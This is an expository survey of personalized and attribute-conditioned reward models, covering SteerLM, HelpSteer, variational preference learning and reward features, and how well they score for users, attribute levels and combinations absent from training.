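# How personalized and attribute-conditioned reward models score for users, attributes and social roles absent from training

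## What a conditioned reward model is and what can be held out

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how much people would like the response. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of responses. They then use its scores to pick the best of several answers from a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT), or to train the language model to give higher-scoring answers, a process called reinforcement learning. Most reward models return the same number whoever is asking. A conditioned reward model takes one more input, which identifies whose preference or which criterion the number should reflect. A ten-paragraph answer about mortgage rates can then score well for a reader who wants every detail and badly for one who wants two lines.

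The extra input can take values that never appeared in training. A new customer may sign up, an operator may request a level of verbosity that no training example had, or someone may want responses scored as those of a doctor or tutor, social roles that carry their own expectations about conduct. The model will return a score in every case, but whether the score is meaningful depends on how far the case is from the training data. Published tests differ considerably in how far their cases are from that data.

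### Turning choices into scores

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) paid labelers to read a Reddit post and choose the better of two summaries. They took a language model that could already summarize, added an output layer that produces a single number, and trained the model to give the chosen summary the higher number. Later systems mostly work the same way.

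The rule that connects numbers to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It makes the chance of preferring response A to response B a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives A a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, of being chosen. Training then penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. If the person chose A, the penalty is 0.31. If the person chose B, it is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores toward each other. Scores of 101 and 100 would also give 0.73, because the probability depends only on the difference, so a score is meaningful only relative to another score.

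### Why one score averages people

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a population in which some users want detailed responses and others want concise ones. Suppose one user of each kind compares the same two responses, and one chooses the detailed response while the other chooses the concise one. If an unconditioned model scores the detailed response 1 point higher, the training penalties for the two choices add up to 0.31 + 1.31 = 1.63 (summed before rounding). If it scores both responses equally, they add up to 0.69 + 0.69 = 1.39, the lowest total that any single pair of scores can reach. Training therefore leads the model to score the responses equally and predict a 50% chance of each choice, even though both users have clear preferences. A conditioned model can give the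 first user a difference of +1 and the second a difference of −1, for a total of 0.63, and larger differences would reduce the total further.

A majority preference helps only a little. If three users prefer detail for every one who prefers brevity, the best single reward difference is about 1.1, which corresponds to a 0.75 probability that a user prefers the detailed response. The model still orders the pair wrongly every time for users who prefer brevity.

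*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes the loss as a game. A player chooses between two responses, and then a user drawn at random says whether the choice was right. If 51% of users firmly prefer one response and 49% the other, the player can be right at most 51% of the time. If the player sees the user before choosing, this rises to 100%. The gain disappears when all users lean the same way. In that case a model that ignores users is often better, because a model that tells users apart may need more training examples to reach the same error.

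Poddar and colleagues simulated two users, one choosing by helpfulness and the other by honesty, and trained an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model on their pooled choices. It predicted 49.8% of choices correctly, about chance. But they had first removed the pairs on which the users agreed, so the result confirms that pooling conflicting preferences can defeat a reward model, without measuring how much pooling hurts in ordinary data. For real users, *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked language models separately for each person and compared each personal ranking with the pooled one. The average correlation was 0.04 with Bradley–Terry scores and 0.43 with Elo ratings. The gap suggests that the near-zero figure is partly due to noise from limited data on each person, though even 0.43 is a fairly weak correlation.

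### Ways to tell the model whose preference counts

The simplest input is a **written profile**, which may list demographic facts, quote the user's own description of what they want, or come from another language model. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads a user's earlier choices, often only 5 to 15 pairs, proposes reasons for them, and writes a short persona from the reasons that best predict choices kept back as a check. A reward model conditioned on text accepts any profile, including one that describes someone unlike every training user.

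**Attribute targets.** Here the input is a set of requested levels for qualities such as helpfulness. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024) describes how SteerLM writes these levels as strings such as "helpfulness:4,correctness:4,toxicity:0", with each quality on a scale from 0 to 4. One model learns to rate responses on these qualities, and a second learns to write responses that fit a requested string. The target therefore guides the second model, but *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that nothing in this original method forces the response to match it. The revised version in that paper uses the probability that a given response has the requested levels. This probability is a conditioned reward because, for a fixed target, it ranks responses by how well they meet that target.

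**A vector inferred from choices.** The last kind of input is a short list of numbers inferred from a user's choices. Poddar and colleagues train an encoder, a network that turns a handful of one user's comparisons into a latent preference variable, and feed that variable to the reward model along with the response. Barreto and colleagues use a simpler model that scores each response on several learned criteria, called reward features, which all users share. Each user has a weight for each feature, and the user's reward is the weighted sum of the scores.

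Suppose the model has two features, detail and brevity. Response A scores 3 on detail and 1 on brevity; response B scores 1 and 3. A user with weights 0.8 and 0.2 gives A a reward of 2.6 and B a reward of 1.4, so the Bradley–Terry rule predicts a choice of A with probability 0.77. Swapping the weights lowers the probability to 0.23. For a new user, the system keeps the features frozen and estimates only the weights, which is a small logistic regression. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) independently arrived at the same structure in *LoRe*, with weights that cannot be negative and must sum to one.

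### Five datasets, three with real users

Three of the datasets that recur in this field record the choices of real people.

- **PRISM.** Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, collected 8,011 conversations between 1,500 participants from 75 countries and 21 language models, many of them on values and controversial subjects. Participants rated competing responses on a sliding scale and also filled in a survey, so each rating links to a personal profile.
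- **Reddit TL;DR.** This is the set of 64,832 summary comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues, with an identifier for the worker who made each choice. The researchers trained their labelers to agree with them, and Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, warn that strict rubrics of this kind remove the disagreement a personalized model is supposed to learn.
- **Chatbot Arena.** On this public website a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad", as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, counted about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, and the total had passed 3 million by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

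The Arena is large, but its early figures average fewer than three votes per user, which is very little data for learning one person's taste. Ryan and colleagues started with a release containing 13,383 users and kept 131 after filtering for people with at least five usable comparisons and for prompts on which tastes might differ.

In the other two datasets the users are simulated.

- **PersonalLLM.** Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, gathered 10,402 prompts with eight responses each and had ten existing reward models score every response. A simulated user is a random set of weights over those ten scores, a recipe that *PAFO* (2026) still follows.
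- **UltraFeedback.** Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, collected about 64,000 instructions with four responses each and had GPT-4 rate every response for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It contains no human users, so later researchers invent them: Poddar and colleagues create one user per quality, while Barreto and colleagues measure 13 properties of the text, such as length, and let each user like or dislike each property, which allows 8,192 different users.

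Zollo and colleagues say that their simulated users don't represent people faithfully, but argue that they are a hard enough test to drive progress on methods. The users' preferences vary enough that the most popular response wins a majority of them on only about half of the prompts. When the researchers instead gave a reward model 500 written personas, one response won a majority on close to 90% of prompts. Unlike people, simulated users apply a fixed formula every time, so a model that recovers the formula can in principle predict every choice.

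### What can be missing from training

The phrase "generalizes to unseen users" can describe tests of very different difficulty. The table lists what a researcher may leave out of training and whether the model gets adaptation examples, which are a few labelled comparisons from the new case provided before the test.

| Missing from training | Example | Adaptation examples |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts for a seen user | A labeler's choices on posts outside the training set | None needed; training already fitted this user |
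| New users from the same population | A random half of the participants | Usually a few, from about 4 to 50; none in a zero-shot test |
| New kinds of user | Someone who values humor, when no training user did | Usually a few; none if a written profile does the work |
| A new level of a known attribute | Verbosity 3, after training on 0, 1, 2 and 4 | None; the number itself is the request |
| A new combination of known levels | High complexity with low verbosity, when the two always rose together | None, for the same reason |
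| A wholly new attribute | Humor, which no annotator rated | None if the model accepts a description in words; otherwise labelled examples |

Barreto and colleagues name the first two rows. Intra-user generalization means a low expected error on new prompts and responses for users who supplied training data. Inter-user generalization means a low expected error over the whole population of users, most of whom supplied none. They prove a bound on this second error that depends on the number of raters as well as the number of comparisons, and they estimate the error by testing on 500 simulated users kept out of training. Chen and colleagues, and later Bose and colleagues, call the two measured quantities seen accuracy and unseen accuracy.

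Zero-shot accuracy on new users does not always measure personalization. In the system of Chen and colleagues, a new user with no labelled comparisons can start from the average of all the seen users. This is a sensible default, but it gives every new user the same scores, so the resulting accuracy measures only how good the average is. A written profile, by contrast, can distinguish two new users before either has made a choice.

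Most papers split their users at random, which makes it easy to confuse new users with new kinds of user. In the most diverse PersonalLLM setting that Bose and colleagues use, nearly every simulated user follows just one of ten underlying reward models, so 1,000 seen users include about 100 who follow each one. An "unseen" user therefore has dozens of very similar users in the training data, and the model being tested has to identify which group the user belongs to. Barreto and colleagues run a harder test in one experiment, where they treat each reward model as a single user, train on all but one, and test on the one left out.

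Models built on feature weights cannot represent a preference that their features don't capture. In the example with detail and brevity, no choice of weights can express a taste for humor, and more adaptation examples will not help because adaptation changes only the weights. How well such a model fits a new user depends on whether the training users, between them, cared about the things the new user cares about.

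A new level of a known attribute, or a new combination of known attributes, still falls on scales the model was trained on, but a new attribute does not. The attribute prediction model in *HelpSteer* (2023) outputs nine labels, so it cannot score a tenth attribute unless someone collects ratings for it and retrains the model. A model that takes criteria as free text accepts a new attribute without retraining, but may not score it correctly.

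### How to read an accuracy figure

Nearly all results in this field are pairwise accuracies, which is the share of response pairs in which the model scores the user's preferred response higher. This measure ignores how far apart the two scores are, so scores of 2 and 1 count the same as scores of 2 and 1.99. Random guessing gets 50%.

The highest achievable accuracy is harder to determine. It is 100% for simulated users who follow a formula and lower for real people, though nobody knows exactly how much lower. On a sample of the TL;DR comparisons, the labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. A model that gives each response the same score for every user cannot approach 100% on data like that. A conditioned model could do better, but only to the extent that the disagreements reflect lasting differences in taste rather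 than wavering or carelessness. So 66% on TL;DR may be a better result than 86% on PersonalLLM.

The most important comparison for a personalized reward model is with a non-personalized baseline, which is trained on the same data but gives a response the same score for every user. A ready-made reward model is too weak a baseline. In the PRISM experiment of Bose and colleagues, such a model reached 57.3% on unseen users, while a plain Bradley–Terry model trained on PRISM reached 61.0%. The 3.7-point gain came from learning what PRISM participants like in general. The non-personalized baseline's score also depends on how much users' tastes differ. On PersonalLLM, it scored 86.4% on unseen users when the simulated tastes were most varied and 93.1% when they were most alike, so a personalized model at 90% would beat it only in the first setting.

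The seen–unseen gap is the accuracy for seen users minus the accuracy for unseen ones. A small gap can mean that a model generalizes well, but a model that ignores users altogether will usually have a small gap too, because it treats everybody alike. On TL;DR, with 100 training comparisons per seen user, the Bradley–Terry baseline of Bose and colleagues scored 60.0% for both seen and unseen users, only ten points above chance. Chen and colleagues report a similar result for their own system on TL;DR, with 59.5% for seen users and 59.2% for unseen users placed at the average. With a single prototype, a setting that cannot personalize, the figures were 59.3% and 59.2%. Because these are nearly the same, the system's small gap mainly shows that it had learned almost nothing specific to individual users.

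A fair comparison therefore needs four numbers, the accuracy of the personalized model and of the baseline on both seen and unseen users. When Bose and colleagues ran Chen and colleagues' system on PRISM, its accuracy was 70.8% for seen users and 59.0% for unseen users, a gap of 11.8 points. The baseline's accuracy also fell, from 64.0% to 61.0%, perhaps because people return to their favourite subjects and training had covered those of the seen users. The personalized system was thus 6.8 points better than the baseline for seen users and 2 points worse for unseen users.

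## SteerLM: attribute targets outside the training data

Attribute targets avoid the problem that made the personalized system fail on PRISM's new users, which was having to infer a person's tastes from a few choices. Instead, the user or whoever runs the chatbot states them as scores, such as helpfulness 4 and verbosity 1. It is less certain that a model can meet a target that appeared in no training example. *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Nvidia system that later researchers on numeric targets keep extending or using as a baseline.

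### Four steps, two models

Training starts from Open Assistant, a public collection of 48,800 conversations with human ratings on 13 attributes. Dong and colleagues kept seven of these (quality, helpfulness, creativity, humor, toxicity, violence and inappropriateness) and rescaled each to a whole number from 0 to 9. Then:

1. A language model learns to read a prompt and a response and write out the seven ratings. This is the attribute prediction model.
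2. The attribute prediction model rates every response in Open Assistant afresh, along with a second collection of 348,600 conversations that had no attribute ratings.
3. A separate language model, the generator, learns to write each response from the prompt and the response's ratings. A user can later put in whatever ratings they would like.
4. The generator writes new responses to requests with quality set to 9. The attribute prediction model rates the results, and the generator trains again on them.

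Replacing the human ratings with predicted ones raised the generator's score from 98.1% to 102.7% of ChatGPT-3.5's on 80 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. Dong and colleagues attribute the gain to the predicted ratings being more consistent.

In step 4, if the generator is asked for humor 9 but writes a response rated 4, that response goes into the training set as an example of humor 4. The label is accurate, but nothing in the process penalizes the generator for missing the requested 9.

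The attribute prediction model rates responses on a fixed list of attributes. Only the generator receives the requested attribute values, so a response gets the same ratings whoever the user is. Using the prediction model as a conditioned reward model requires a further calculation.

### From five ratings to one conditioned score

*HelpSteer* replaced the written-out ratings with numerical outputs and added five attributes of its own, each on a scale from 0 to 4. Helpfulness is overall usefulness. Correctness means complete and free of factual errors, and coherence means consistent and easy to follow. Complexity runs from language a child could understand to language an expert would use, and verbosity is the amount of detail. Suppose the scorer rates two responses like this:

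| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Response B | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

A weighted sum can combine the attribute scores into one. *HelpSteer2* uses 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence, the weights that best separated good from bad responses on the prompts of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. With these weights, A scores 7.6 and B scores 6.15. A user who dislikes long answers could add a weight of −1 for verbosity, which lowers A to 4.6 and B to 5.15, so B scores higher.

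The other way is to compare each response's ratings with a target profile and choose the closest. For a target of 4, 4, 4, 3, 1 (an expert-level answer in few words), the squared differences add up to 8 for A and 2 for B, so B wins again. The two methods can disagree, because a negative weight on verbosity always favours a response rated 0 for verbosity over an otherwise identical one rated 1, whereas a verbosity target of 1 favours the response rated 1.

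Both methods apply the weights or the target after the scorer has rated the response, so a new target changes the final calculation but not the ratings. The scorer can still misjudge responses unlike most of those the annotators rated, which may include terse, expert-level answers. Annotators also agree less about style than about substance. In *HelpSteer2*, their agreement was 0.79 for helpfulness, 0.55 for verbosity and 0.43 for complexity, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The generator's task is harder than the scorer's because it has to produce a response that matches the target values it is given.

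### The correction in SteerLM 2.0

SteerLM 2.0, the revision in *HelpSteer2*, tries to make the generator's responses match the request. It starts by defining an ideal generator with Bayes' rule:

P(response | target, prompt) ∝ P(target | prompt, response) × P(response | prompt)

The last factor is how likely an ordinary language model is to write the response. The factor before it is how likely the response is to have the requested ratings. The scorer returns only one number per attribute, so the method turns each number into a Beta distribution, a bell-like curve, to get probabilities. For a response rated 2, the curve has a standard deviation of 0.4, which makes the response likely to match a request for 2 and very unlikely to match a request for 4.

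Training then minimizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the ideal generator and the model being trained. In practice, the original SteerLM generator produces ten responses to a prompt. Each response gets a weight proportional to its probability under the ideal generator divided by its probability under the original generator, and the ten weights sum to 1. Each response also gets a share, computed the same way but with the trained model's probability in place of the ideal generator's. Training makes a response more likely if its weight exceeds its share (for example, 0.4 against 0.1) and less likely if the share is larger.

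The method allows many targets, but the developers trained it on only one: 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for complexity and verbosity. They ran two rounds on 20,000 prompts. The score on MT Bench, a set of two-turn questions that a GPT-4 model grades from 1 to 10, rose from 8.17 to 8.28. Scores on three other benchmarks stayed flat or fell slightly. The largest change, from 31.1 to 29.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, is within the noise. All four benchmarks measure general quality or accuracy, not whether responses match the requested ratings, so the published results don't show whether the KL loss fixed the problem it was meant to fix.

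The three versions of SteerLM cover few combinations of ratings between them:

| Version | Requests in training | Requests in quality tests | Steering tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Combinations found in the rated conversations | Quality and helpfulness 9, the rest 0 | Toxicity at 0, 3, 6 and 9; humor on two prompts |
| *HelpSteer* | Combinations found in Open Assistant | Creativity, humor and toxicity 0, the rest 4 | Complexity and verbosity, one at a time |
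| SteerLM 2.0 | As found in 100,000 rated conversations, then only 4, 4, 4, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 4, 2, 2 | None |

### An unseen level

No version of SteerLM was trained with an attribute level deliberately left out, so there is no direct measurement of how it behaves at an unseen level. The steering tests show only how the generator responds along scales it was trained on.

Dong and colleagues requested four levels of toxicity on 100 provocative prompts and had an automatic classifier score the answers. The average score rose by less at each level, from 0.063 to 0.086, 0.096 and 0.104. Raising verbosity in *HelpSteer* lengthened the average answer from 422 to 1,125 characters. Raising complexity had a much weaker effect, moving the reading level from 8.5 to 9.1 US school grades. Humor had a more abrupt effect. When prompted with "Tell me a joke", the model told one at humor 9 but replied that it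 knew none at 6 or below. This is only one prompt, but it gives reason to doubt that behaviour at a missing level can be inferred from the levels on either side.

An attribute level also has no fixed meaning outside the dataset that defined it, so the same request means something different when moved from the original HelpSteer model to the *HelpSteer2* model. Responses average 497 characters and a verbosity of 1.5 in the original HelpSteer data, compared with 1,493 characters and a verbosity of 2.0 in *HelpSteer2*. The default request changed accordingly, from 4 for both complexity and verbosity in the earlier model to 2 for both in the later one, which its developers found gave better answers.

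Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, condition their generator on scores with one decimal place, and suggest that SteerLM's coarse levels may limit its ability to generalize to higher levels. In their test with a single reward, the reward obtained rose with the reward requested. They take this as a sign that the model might follow requests above its training range, but their main experiments keep every request inside that range. There is therefore reasonable, though indirect, evidence for filling gaps between known levels, but little more than this suggestion to support going beyond the ends of the scale.

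### An unseen combination

A combination of attribute values can be absent from training because it is rare or because it is impossible. A short, expert-level answer is probably just rare. *HelpSteer* never requested one, since it varied complexity and verbosity separately, and in its printed example about gravity the more complex answer is also longer. SteerLM's fourth step doesn't supply the missing combination either, because it requests only combinations already in the data.

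Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, argue that SteerLM may respond unpredictably to attribute targets that no response can meet. Their example is a request to summarize *Romeo and Juliet* with helpfulness 10 and verbosity 1, which may be impossible. The argument is plausible, but they did not test it. When they ran SteerLM as a baseline, they paired each of five verbosity levels with the highest helpfulness that occurred with it in the data, so every combination they requested had already occurred in a real response.

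Their own method, Directional Preference Alignment, asks for a trade-off instead of a point. The user gives a direction, v, and the reward is

R = v₁ × helpfulness + v₂ × verbosity

With v = (0.8, −0.6), for example, each point of helpfulness raises the score by 0.8 and each point of verbosity lowers it by 0.6. Some available response is always best under such a rule, so a request cannot be infeasible. In each later round of training, the generator writes 16 responses for each of five random directions per prompt and learns from the highest-scoring one. The directions range from (1, 0), where only helpfulness counts, to (0.71, −0.71), where helpfulness and brevity count equally.

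On 2,000 validation prompts, Wang and colleagues tried ten evenly spaced directions, apparently over the same range (the paper prints the last one without its minus sign). Their model achieved a better trade-off between helpfulness and verbosity than SteerLM. They scored responses with their own reward model, which favours a generator trained against it, but their model also beat SteerLM when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge. Some of the ten exact directions may have been new to the generator, though each had close neighbours in training. They did not try a direction such as (0.5, −0.87), where brevity outweighs helpfulness, which would be a real test of unseen weights. The formula could score responses for that direction, but it is unknown what the generator would write.

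Yang and colleagues deal with rare combinations more directly. In their dialogue data, scores for harmlessness and helpfulness cluster in the middle, and few responses score high on both. They therefore have their model generate responses to prompts that request the maximum for every reward but one and a random value for the remaining one. They train only on responses that reward models score above a threshold on at least one reward. Each round of generation and training improved the trade-offs the model could reach. Once the model has trained on such responses, the combination is no longer unseen.

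Users of this system give each reward a weight, and a formula turns the weights into reward targets. With two rewards and weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the first target is the maximum and the second is 40% of the way up its range. Yang and colleagues tested weights in steps of 0.1 and got better trade-offs than two methods based on reinforcement learning, using about a tenth of the computing time of the slower one. The weights never appear in training, so in a narrow sense all of them are new. But the formula always sets at least one reward's target to its maximum, and the extra training rounds had already covered targets of that kind.

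*Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (2025) presents a more recent method that also uses HelpSteer's attributes. Its test on these attributes compares average scores, which are highest when a response is high on every attribute. A model could therefore do well on the test and still be unable to produce responses with high complexity and low verbosity.

### An unseen attribute

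A scorer with fixed outputs cannot rate attributes absent from its training, and a newer scorer can cover fewer attributes than its predecessor. The *HelpSteer* scorer could rate humor because its training included Open Assistant's labels. The *HelpSteer2* scorer is generally stronger, but its five outputs do not include humor.

An attribute left out of the request can shift as the generator targets the others. *HelpSteer* retrained its generator several times, leaving out a different attribute each time. Without correctness, the MT Bench score fell from 7.54 to 6.92 while the reading level rose from 8.7 to 9.0, so the answers used more advanced language but were less useful. Without complexity, the reading level fell to 8.0.

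A fixed list of attributes can cover new ones if it is long and general enough to express them as mixtures of those already listed. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Steerable by Design*, for a generator with about 3 billion parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of them recognizable topics or styles. They grouped the useful features into 844 units. Throughout pretraining, they gave the generator a list of units present in or absent from the upcoming passage, through a channel separate from the text.

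Steering toward a new concept requires a set of weights over the 844 units. These can be fitted from 144 examples of text with and without the concept, or predicted from a one-sentence description. Predicting them by matching the sentence to the units' descriptions worked badly. The cosine similarity between the predicted and fitted weights was only 0.03, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. A correction learned on one set of concepts raised the similarity to 0.41 for concepts outside that set.

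A similarity of 0.41 is still far from a match, but the steering worked better than that figure suggests. Judging from the paper's robustness tests, before any attack a language model rated how strongly the concept came through at about 1.3 out of 2 with fitted weights and 1.2 with a sentence alone. This is the clearest measured success with unseen attributes among these systems, but it is a result for a generator, and each test targeted only one concept. Reward models that take criteria in words face a different problem, since they judge responses instead of writing them.

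### Numbers against words

If a sentence can specify a new attribute, it may also be a better way than a numeric score to request a familiar one. Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) compared the two forms in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*. Their method, ALT, conditions a generator on phrases such as "Harmless and very helpful", while their version of SteerLM received the same information as "harmful:0, helpful:2".

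Over 20 rounds of training, ALT produced 49% more responses in the best category and 50% fewer harmful ones. SteerLM also became less harmful, but largely by becoming less helpful, for example by refusing to answer or changing the subject. SteerLM's perplexity, a measure of how unlikely its text is under the model it started from, became very large, while ALT's stayed close to that of a standard alignment method.

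Abadal Lloret and colleagues tested a much-altered SteerLM. They replaced the attribute prediction model with GPT-3.5, cut the attributes to two, and swapped one large round of training on existing data for repeated rounds on the model's own output. They also dropped the penalty that normally keeps a model near its starting point. ALT trained under the same conditions, so the comparison between feedback in words and feedback in numbers is still fair, but the perplexity result may not apply to SteerLM as Nvidia built it. In *HelpSteer*, with a different reference model, SteerLM had a perplexity of 2.9, against 8.2 for the same model trained without attributes. High perplexity also isn't always a bad sign, since the responses that people preferred in the ALT dialogue data had a perplexity of about 190.

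The experiment also did not test the pair "harmful:1, helpful:2". Its four categories translate into four pairs of numbers, and the only harmful one is "harmful:1, helpful:0", so the model had seen both of these levels but never together. Testing the pair would have helped show whether the model had learned two separate scales or just four labels.

The November 2026 results also favour written instructions over numeric levels. Castillo and colleagues trained two copies of an older open model, Pythia-2.8B, on the same steered conversations. One copy received a SteerLM-style list of units with levels, and the other received a plain written instruction. The written instruction steered more strongly than their new model, in a comparison they say favoured the instruction, while the list steered less strongly than the new model. These are small models, and the list used machine-derived units instead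 of the human-rated qualities in the original SteerLM.

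## Variational preference learning: inferring a new user from a few comparisons

Requests in numbers or words work only when someone can state what they want. Many people can't, though they can usually say which of two answers they like better. Variational preference learning (VPL), developed by Poddar and colleagues, starts from such choices. A new user makes two to eight of them, and the encoder infers the latent preference variable from them without any retraining. VPL therefore takes little compute to run, but its inferences depend on what the encoder learned from earlier users.

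### From a few answers to a score

Suppose a new customer of a chatbot company sees four questions, each with a prompt and two responses, and picks a response each time. VPL then takes these steps:

1. A language model reads each prompt together with one of its responses and turns the text into a list of numbers, called an embedding.
2. A small network combines the embeddings of the chosen and the rejected response into one vector per question.
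3. A self-attention layer, which lets the network weigh the questions against each other, merges these vectors into a mean and a spread for the latent variable, z. In the language experiments z has 512 or 1,024 dimensions.
4. The system draws a value of z from that distribution, joins it to the embedding of a new prompt and response, s, and passes both to a network that returns the score r(s, z).

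Suppose z has one dimension, and training has put users who care about helpfulness near +1 and users who care about honesty near −1. The customer's four answers give a distribution over z with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.3. If the sampled z is 0.8, the reward model might score a helpful but overconfident response 1.5 and a more candid one 0.6, so the Bradley–Terry rule predicts a 71% chance that the customer prefers the first. For a customer at −0.8, the two scores might be swapped.

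### The training objective

Training requires a record of which choices came from the same person, but no other information about them. For each labelled pair, VPL encodes a sample of the same user's other answers into z and uses z to predict the choice. It maximizes

E[log P(choice | pair, z)] − β × KL(q(z | answers) ‖ p(z))

The first term is the log-probability that the Bradley–Terry rule gives to the user's actual choice, averaged over draws of z from the encoder's distribution q. The second term is the KL divergence between q and the prior p, which is a bell curve representing a user about whom nothing is known. The coefficient β weights this penalty.

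For the customer above, the KL divergence from a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is 1.07. It would be zero if the encoder returned the prior, but then z would carry no information about the customer. The usual reason for such a penalty is to keep users close together, so that nearby values of z have similar meanings and a new user who falls between training users still gets sensible scores.

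Surprisingly, Poddar and colleagues list β as 0.0001 for one dataset in their language experiments and 0 for the other, UltraFeedback. If these values are right, the penalty was switched off in their main language tests, and nothing in the objective encouraged the space between known kinds of user to be meaningful. Repeating the labelled pairs seems to have mattered more in practice. They found that the encoder learned well on larger datasets only if each pair appeared four or eight times, each time with a different sample of the user's other answers.

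### Reward scaling and the choice of questions

Choices show which response a user prefers but give little information about how large the difference in scores should be. For a user who chooses consistently, larger differences always fit the data better, so the scale of the scores may depend on the details of training. The scale doesn't matter when the model ranks two responses for one person, but when developers train a single language model or robot on the rewards of many users, the users with the largest scores dominate.

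Poddar and colleagues replace each item's score with its average probability of beating the other items in a sample. If an item would beat three others with probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, its reward is 0.7. The reward lies between 0 and 1 for every user. In a simulated navigation task, where an agent had to infer which goal the user preferred, this version succeeded more often than unscaled VPL.

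Poddar and colleagues also let the system choose its questions. A question that everybody answers the same way doesn't help tell users apart, so the system looks for the set of questions whose answers would carry the most information about z. It samples candidate sets and runs the encoder on every possible pattern of answers to each set, 4 patterns for two questions and 256 for eight. The selection is done once, after training, and every new user gets the same questions. In simulated control tasks, the system performed as well with the selected questions as with twice as many random ones. Poddar and colleagues did not test this selection method on language. Another weakness is that the questions that best separate the training users may not touch on whatever makes a new user different.

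### The original language tests

The first dataset, Pets, has a single prompt that asks for a sentence about a pet. GPT-4 wrote 100 sentences about each of four animals. Two simulated users both like birds best and rabbits least, but one prefers dogs to cats and the other cats to dogs. The encoder receives one to four of a user's choices between dogs and cats.

The second, UltraFeedback-P, has one type of simulated user for each quality rated in UltraFeedback. The two-type version covers helpfulness and honesty, and the four-type version adds instruction-following and truthfulness.

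| Test | Language model | Non-personalized baseline | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, all pairs | GPT-2 | 94.92% | 100% |
| Pets, dogs against cats only | GPT-2 | 63.27% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback-P, two types | GPT-2 | 49.84% | 74.75% |
| UltraFeedback-P, two types | Llama 2 7B | 47.17% | 76.41% |
| UltraFeedback-P, four types | GPT-2 | 53.48% | 61.49% |

The GPT-2 figures average three training runs, while the Llama figures come from one. Poddar and colleagues also tried distributional preference learning, an earlier method that predicts a range of rewards for each response instead of a single number. On UltraFeedback-P it scored slightly below the baseline with GPT-2 and 2.3 points above it with Llama, but well below VPL with both models. The method can represent disagreement among users but cannot identify which user is asking.

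The size of these gains depends heavily on how the researchers filtered the pairs. For two user types, they removed every pair on which the users agreed, which left about 4,000 pairs per user and limited any model that ignores the user to 50% accuracy. For four types, they removed the pairs on which all four agreed and those that a given user had rated as equal, which left about 7,500 per user. Some users still agree on some of these pairs, so the baseline can learn a little.

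The questions were also probably easier than those a deployed system would have. The encoder's examples came from a fixed pool of 100 pairs for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama, which Poddar and colleagues compare to a survey from which each user answers a few items. In the two-type version, the two types of user disagree on every pair, so one answer is in principle enough to identify a user's type, and an encoder could memorize which type picks which response.

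With four user types, a question may fail to separate two of them, and this seems to lower accuracy a great deal. When Poddar and colleagues trained on only the honesty user from the four-type data, VPL reached 77.16% and the ordinary baseline 77.04%, so VPL does no harm when everyone agrees. The result also suggests that much of the gap between 61.49% and 77% comes from failing to work out which type the user is, although honesty may just be easier to predict than the other three qualities.

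### What these tests held out

Each test item was a new user only in the loose sense that it came with its own sample of answers. Those answers always came from one of the two or four user types in the training data. VPL was never tested, for example, on a truthfulness user after training on only the other three types. Barreto and colleagues likewise note that VPL could in principle generalize to new users, but that its developers assessed only intra-user generalization.

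The robot experiments had more variety. In one, 100 simulated users ranked five places in a home where a robot could put a bowl. There are 120 possible rankings, so leaving some out of training would have tested the model on new kinds of user, but Poddar and colleagues describe no such split.

Poddar and colleagues came closest to testing VPL on unfamiliar users when they reversed some of the answers given to the encoder at test time. VPL still outperformed the baseline with 25% of the answers reversed, but only matched it at 50%, when the answers hold no information about the user. They take this as evidence about new users who share the preferences of training users but "may not answer questions in exactly the same way".

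The two types of user always disagree, so reversing an answer turns it into the one the other type would have given. The test therefore measures whether the encoder can identify a user's type when some answers match the other type. If each of eight answers has a 25% chance of being reversed, a majority vote identifies the type about 93% of the time, compared with 75% for two answers. This fits the finding that more answers made VPL more robust. The test doesn't measure how well the encoder handles a user with different tastes, whose answers follow neither type's pattern.

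A new user might want short responses when the system was trained only on users of the helpfulness and honesty types. If five of this user's eight answers happen to match the helpfulness type, the encoder may place the user among the helpfulness users, or somewhere between the two groups, where the reward model has had little or no training. Neither position represents a preference for brevity, because predicting the training users' choices didn't require the model to learn one.

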